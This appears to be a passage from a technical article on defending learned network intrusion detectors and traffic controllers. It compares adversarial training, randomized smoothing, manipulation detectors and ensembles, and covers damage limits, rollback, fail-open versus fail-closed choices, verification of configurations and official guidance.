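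A system can let a model choose actions within limits set by rules. Suppose a controller may reduce a customer group's network capacity by at most 10% of its current level each hour. This prevents a sudden cut, but an attacker who misleads the controller for ten hours can still reduce capacity to about 35% of its original level (0.9¹⁰). A fixed minimum of 80% would stop the reduction in the third hour, but it would also prevent the controller from moving more than 20% of the group's original capacity elsewhere in a real emergency.

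Like signatures, such limits protect only against harm that somebody anticipated. Attackers can also exploit them. Ptacek and Newsham suggested a list of addresses that a detector must never block, so that forged attacks couldn't cut off important servers. They also pointed out that an attacker who can forge connections from a listed address can avoid being blocked.

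## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defender can make a model harder to mislead, or limit the damage once an attacker has misled it. Research on learned detectors concentrates on the first approach. Most of the experiments below altered feature values rather than packets on a network.

### Training on altered traffic

Adversarial training shows the model altered attacks with their correct labels. The training algorithm looks for model parameters θ that solve

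min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Ω of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label and E is the average over the training data. For each example, the inner step finds the permitted change δ that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer step then adjusts the model to reduce that loss.

The number of false alarms a defence adds depends on what Ω permits. The three-feature detector from the section on evasion gave an attack flow a score of 1.7 and raised an alarm above 1.0. If the attacker can move every feature by 0.5, the score falls to 0.75. To catch that flow with the same weights, the detector would need a threshold below 0.75, and every normal flow scoring between the new threshold and 1.0 would become a false alarm. But the attacker can't directly set the number of bytes that the victim returns. With that feature fixed, the score falls only to 1.05, so the original threshold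 still catches the flow.

Recent work therefore restricts the inner step to plausible traffic. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, require altered traffic to follow protocol rules and match the device's normal behaviour. Mukhef (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)*, trained a neural network on altered flows that respect such limits. The network outperformed tuned tree-based models under attack on two public datasets and stayed competitive on unaltered traffic.

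The inner step also slows training. If it uses 40 gradient steps, each pass through the training data takes roughly 40 times as long as usual. Adding random noise to the training data is faster, but random changes are rarely the most harmful ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, measured how much adding noise during training helps. They retrained ACID, a neural network that sorts traffic into known classes, using either the same noise for every feature or BARS, which adjusts the noise to each feature because a change that is trivial for one may be large for another. They then tried to disguise password-guessing flows by moving each feature by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the disguise worked.

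| Attack | Original model | Same noise for all features | BARS noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| Projected gradient descent | 100% | 48% | 40% |
| GAN-based attack | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Retraining more than halved the success of the gradient attack but barely affected the GAN-based one. A developer who had tested only random changes would have chosen the wrong noise and had no warning of the GAN-based attack.

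Retraining doesn't always reduce accuracy. In another test, Wang and colleagues used BARS noise to retrain CADE, which flags traffic unlike any known class. Its false alarm rate fell from 3.5% to 1.9%, and it still missed none of the new attacks. At that rate, a million flows would still produce 19,000 false alarms.

### Features that are hard to change

A designer can also build a detector mainly on features that the attacker doesn't control. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) sorts the features of three datasets by who controls them. An attacker can directly set 14 of 25 features in CIC-IDS-2018, 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022. These features include port numbers, packet sizes and the control flags in packet headers. Other features depend on the attacker's behaviour over a longer period, or on the machine that replies.

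The line between features an attacker can and can't control isn't always clear. Li counts the bytes a server sends back as uncontrollable, but an intruder can often increase them by requesting a larger page. The features an attacker can change may also be the most informative. If the three-feature detector kept only the number of bytes returned, the attack flow would score 0.3 and a normal flow one standard deviation above average would score 0.6, so no threshold could catch the attack without also flagging the normal flow.

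The best evidence for this approach comes from Han and colleagues' attack on Kitsune, which succeeded much less often against flow summaries than against packet-level statistics. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of the effect on false alarms. When they applied two feature-selection methods to CADE, the overall false-alarm rate fell from 3.5% to 2.8% with one and 3.1% with the other, but the rate for one class of known traffic rose from 1.1% to 2.3% and 1.4%, respectively. That test didn't include evasion.

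### Combining several models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, so an attacker has to evade more than one of them. How much this helps depends on the voting rule. In Alatawi's experiment, 41% of altered flows passed a model that the attacker had not targeted. If three such models erred independently, 37% of the flows would still pass a majority vote, but only 7% would pass all three. Raising an alarm whenever any model flags a flow is therefore much safer. But if each model wrongly flags 0.1% of normal flows, that rule produces about 3,000 false alerts a day in the million-flow network, compared with 1,000 for a single model. Running three models also takes three times the computing. The real benefit would be smaller, because altered traffic that evades one model tends to evade others.

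More members don't necessarily make an ensemble more robust. Wang and colleagues varied the number of small autoencoders in Kitsune while keeping its detection performance almost constant. They measured the average distance that features could move without changing the verdict. This distance was 4.55 with two autoencoders and 0.46 with 32, then rose to 2.58 with 64.

A random forest is itself an ensemble, in which many decision trees vote. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared a random forest with two neural networks on 1.2 million flows from an IoT dataset. They call one network a CNN, though it consists of fully connected layers. The other is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design usually applied to sequences. The table shows accuracy before and after attacks of different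 sizes, with size measured in standard deviations per feature.

| Model | No attack | FGSM, 0.01 | Projected gradient descent, 0.01 | Projected gradient descent, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CNN" | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

The forest was the most accurate model without an attack, but its accuracy collapsed under the smallest change, even though the attacker had calculated that change for the CNN. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the sharp thresholds in decision trees, where a tiny change to one feature can send a flow down a different branch. They recommend the CNN for working networks, although it is about one percentage point less accurate than the forest on unaltered traffic.

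That recommendation goes further than the experiment supports. The 30 features included a flow identifier and the time of each flow, so the forest may have learned when the dataset's makers staged each attack. If so, shifting the recorded time slightly would remove the main information it relied on. A forest trained without those two features might be much more robust. Raj and colleagues also used only one dataset and acknowledge that their altered records wouldn't correspond to working packets.

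### Spotting the alteration itself

A defender can leave the model unchanged and add a second detector that looks for signs of manipulation. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, built two such detectors against PANDA, an attack from 2024. PANDA turns 235 packets into a square image with one row per packet and one column per bit. It changes only the 32 columns that encode the time gaps between packets, then converts the image back into traffic.

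The first detector examines where the autoencoder's rebuilding errors occur. It calculates

S = error in the timing columns / error in all columns

and raises an alarm when S is at least 0.16. For security cameras, S averaged about 0.04 on unaltered traffic and 0.32 on altered traffic. Across all devices, the detector caught 99.7% of 39,058 altered images and wrongly flagged two of 39,058 unaltered ones. The average hides a serious gap, because on one smart light bulb it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans.

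The second detector is a small autoencoder trained only on the timing of normal packets. It caught 98.6% of 1,342 altered sequences and raised one false alarm on 1,342 unaltered ones. One false alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate in a busy network.

The attack was weaker than these figures suggest. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as packets, they had to round the timing to whole microseconds, and the anomaly scores returned almost to their original malicious level. Kitsune-style software would probably have caught much of that traffic on its own. The first detector's result applies only to images in the computer's memory, where PANDA could change a bit from 0 to 0.5. No packet can carry such a value, and it is presumably easy to spot.

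### Guarantees within a fixed distance

Certified robustness replaces a test against particular attacks with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the verdict. The usual method is randomized smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee. The defender adds random noise to the features many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common verdict. If that verdict has a probability p above one half, it can't change as long as the attacker moves the features by a total distance of less than

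R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

In the three-feature example, noise with a σ of 0.25 gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.28. The attack flow's score of 1.7 is 2.5 standard deviations above the threshold, so about 99.4% of noisy copies raise an alarm. The guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.5, or about 0.63. The FGSM attack moved each of the three features by 0.37, for a total distance of 0.64, which is just beyond the guaranteed distance.

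In practice, the defender estimates p from a limited number of copies and uses a cautious lower bound. Li used 200 copies. Even if all 200 agree, the lower bound on p is only 96.6%, which limits R to about 0.46 when σ is 0.25.

Li applied smoothing to two language models trained to classify flows described in text, adding noise only to the features an attacker can set. The table shows certified accuracy, which is the share of test flows that a model classifies correctly and is guaranteed to keep classifying correctly if those features change by no more than the stated distance. The larger distance covers an attacker who changes every one of those features by 0.05.

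| Dataset and model | Distance 0.05, ordinary training | Distance 0.05, noise training | Larger distance, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 21% | 76% | 69% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 14% | 68% | 55% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 33% | 82% | 65% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 57% | 100% | 100% |

On RT-IoT2022, the same training gave a certified accuracy of only 3% and 4% at the larger distance. Doubling the number of noisy training copies raised certified accuracy to 76% and 69%, although Li doesn't present these as results for the larger distance. The method therefore has to be tuned and checked for each network.

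The LLaMA model abstained on 68% of the CIC-IDS-2018 flows when every feature was noisy and on 8% when only the attacker's features were. Much of that difference came from testing the model with noise it hadn't been trained on. Li's version had an advantage of 4 to 19 percentage points over a model trained for noise in every feature.

The guarantees also cover only small changes to the input. An attacker who can change each of the 14 controllable features in CIC-IDS-2018 by 0.15 can move the input a distance of up to 0.56, but the guarantees extend to 0.46 at most. Adding more noise raises that maximum but makes correct classification harder. For LLaMA on this dataset, raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1.00 reduced the smoothed model's accuracy from 82% to 78%.

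Computing time may rule the method out for a large language model. Each flow requires 220 model runs, 20 to choose the verdict and 200 to estimate its probability. The total time Li reports works out to roughly 7 to 20 seconds per flow on a high-end graphics processor. Certifying a million flows a day would occupy at least 80 such processors.

Smaller models are much faster to certify. Wang and colleagues certified 1,000 Kitsune samples in about 20 seconds, using 10,000 noisy copies of each and an approximation of the normal distribution. The exact calculation took about 186 seconds and gave an average certified distance of 0.16 on the Mirai data, compared with 0.42 for the approximation. An operator should confirm that the approximation preserves the guarantee before relying on the larger distance.

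Distance between feature values is also a poor measure of some traffic changes, such as when an attacker pads packets, delays them and inserts dummy ones at the same time. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier certificates give limited protection against such combinations, and derives one that covers them. It reports stronger guarantees than earlier methods on six traffic models. But a certificate proves only that the verdict is stable, so a model that misclassifies an intrusion as normal traffic can have that error certified.

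### Tests by attackers who know the defence

A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, as long as the change stays within the guaranteed distance. The other defences need to be tested against an attacker who knows about them and tries to get around them. Bunzel and Siwakoti explicitly assumed an attacker unaware of their detectors. Wang and colleagues used standard attacks, none designed to defeat the retraining. Raj and colleagues note that many defences fail when attackers adapt to them, though they didn't test any themselves.

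One reason is that a defence can block a method of searching for an evasion without removing the evasion. Suppose a developer makes the three-feature detector round each input to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to an input usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero, FGSM finds no direction to follow, and the defence appears perfect. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the direction from the unrounded formula and move each feature by 0.4. The new score is 0.94, and the flow passes.

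Filters for altered inputs fail in a related way, because they learn what existing attacks look like. Kumar and colleagues designed NetDiffuser to get past such a filter, and with the filter in place, the attack did more damage than plain FGSM.

An informed attacker could try something similar against Bunzel and Siwakoti's first detector. Suppose the timing columns contribute 32 units of error and the other columns 68, so S is 0.32. If the attacker alters the other columns until they contribute 170 units, S falls to 32/202, or just under 0.16, and the detector raises no alarm. However, the total error has doubled, so the original autoencoder may now flag the traffic. The two detectors together could still be useful, but only a test against an attacker who optimises against both would show how useful.

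A good test of a defence gives the attacker full knowledge, recalculates the attack on the defended model and gradually increases the permitted change. If the attack still fails when it can change the features without limit, it is probably faulty, because an unlimited attacker could copy a normal flow. The test should also report false alarms at each setting, since a detector can resist every evasion by flagging all traffic.

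### Limiting the damage

No defence above stops every altered flow, so an operator also has to limit the harm a wrong verdict can do. If the operator caps how many devices a controller may change per hour, the number affected can't exceed that rate multiplied by the time staff take to notice the fault. With a cap of five devices an hour and staff who notice within two hours, the controller can damage at most ten. The same cap would make an emergency repair of 200 devices take 40 hours, so authorised staff need a way to raise it.

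Caps work best with actions that the operator can reverse. Moving traffic to another path is easy to undo, while deleting a database may not be. Some effects remain even after a reversal. For example, restoring a missing block does not remove an intruder who entered while it was gone.

A staged release, which starts with a small part of the network, quickly reveals crashes and large increases in false alarms. A new detector running on 1% of the million-flow network classifies 10,000 flows a day. If its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, its daily false alerts would rise from about 10 to 20, which staff could notice. But that 1% contains only one attack every ten days on average, so a drop in the detection rate could go unnoticed for months unless the operator tests the detector by replaying known attacks. Staging also delays protection against new attacks, which is why Cloudflare and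 CrowdStrike had skipped it for their rules.

If a new version of the model fails, the operator can restore the last version known to work. This is quick if the old model, its feature-extraction code and its settings were kept together, since an old model may give wrong results on features that new software calculates differently. After gradual poisoning, the previous version may be corrupt too, so the operator needs an older copy that has been reviewed and provenance records that show which data to distrust.

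A shut-off switch disables the learned component without stopping the rest of the network. Staff must be able to reach it when the network is failing, which Cloudflare's engineers struggled to do in 2019. They also need to know what will replace the component. A detector can fall back on signature matching, and a traffic controller can keep its last safe settings or return to a fixed formula.

### Failing open or closed

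The designer of a detector in the path of traffic has to choose what happens when it stops working. It can fail open, which lets traffic through without inspection, or fail closed, which blocks all traffic.

In the million-flow network, a one-hour failure affects about 42,000 flows, and on average fewer than one of them is malicious. Failing closed blocks about 100,000 legitimate flows for every attack it stops. That may be worthwhile for a control system whose failure could injure people, but not for a public website.

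The averages no longer apply if the attacker causes the failure. Smith and colleagues' slow-to-match packets could disable Snort. If an intruder did the same to a detector that fails open, they could send the real attack immediately afterwards. If the detector fails closed, the same packets would cut off every legitimate user. An operator can reduce both risks by keeping simple rules running when the model stops. At the detection rates from the previous section, the system would catch 7 attacks a day instead of 9.7 while the model was down, and it wouldn't have to block everyone.

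The software also needs a separate "no score" value, which Cloudflare's old proxy lacked, so that each customer can choose what to do when the score is missing.

### Checking a configuration before applying it

Network engineers can test some network changes more rigorously than they can test a machine-learning model. Bilal and colleagues point out that networking has mature methods for checking whether a proposed configuration would cut off part of the network or break a policy. A verification program builds a mathematical model of the forwarding rules, works out where every possible packet would go, and checks the result against invariants, which are conditions that must always hold.

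Take an office with 256 servers, numbered 0 to 255. Server 70 holds the payroll, and servers 80 to 100 deliver video. All traffic from switch A passes through a firewall to switch C, which connects to the servers. The operator has set two invariants:

- No packet from the guest network may reach server 70.
- Staff must be able to reach server 70.

The link to the firewall is congested, and a learned controller proposes to send traffic for servers 64 to 127 directly from A to C. The range covers the video servers, and the change would relieve the congestion.

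The verification program calculates which packets would take the new path. They include packets from guests to server 70, which the firewall currently drops. Nothing on the new path drops them, so the first invariant fails. The program rejects the change and returns the example of a guest packet for server 70 that travels from A to C. The controller then proposes the direct path only for servers 80 to 100, a range that doesn't contain server 70. Both invariants now hold, so the change can proceed.

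The forwarding rules treat whole ranges of addresses and ports alike, so the program can compare a few ranges instead of trying each packet. With 1,000 guest addresses, 256 servers and 65,536 port numbers, trying each packet would mean testing almost 17 billion combinations. Comparing ranges gives a complete answer for the modelled network, whereas a test with sample packets could easily miss server 70.

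An update can temporarily violate a network's safety requirements even if the final configuration meets them. Suppose a new path goes from A through switch B to C, but B currently sends such traffic back to A. If the operator updates A first, packets circulate between A and B until B is updated too. Updating B first avoids the loop. Bilal and colleagues regard such temporary violations as the harder part of changing a network, so a check should cover each intermediate step.

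Verification also takes work, because somebody has to write the invariants and keep the model of the network accurate. Even then, a faulty cable or router may behave differently from the model. The check in this example doesn't cover capacity, so a path that is secure but too slow would pass. Bilal and colleagues add that even when a verification method is proven, a language-model agent's ability to use it has to be tested separately.

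### What official guidance asks for

Official documents call for many of these measures but leave most thresholds to the operator. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, is voluntary and sets no requirements for networks. It names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion that have remained effective, and warns that they trade accuracy for robustness and require more computing power. It also advises developers to test defences against strong attackers who adapt to them.

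In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as power grids and water plants. The agencies ask operators to consider whether AI suits the task, keep people responsible for decisions, design systems so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations, and include AI failures in their incident-response plans. The guidance is advisory and wasn't written for telephone or office networks, but operators of those networks face the same choice about what should happen when a model fails.

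The European standards body ETSI sets out 13 security principles for AI systems in its standard EN 304 223. For operators, these include keeping logs, watching for unexpected changes in a model's behaviour and being able to restore a known good state. Operators still have to decide how many devices a controller may change in an hour and which invariants a configuration must satisfy.
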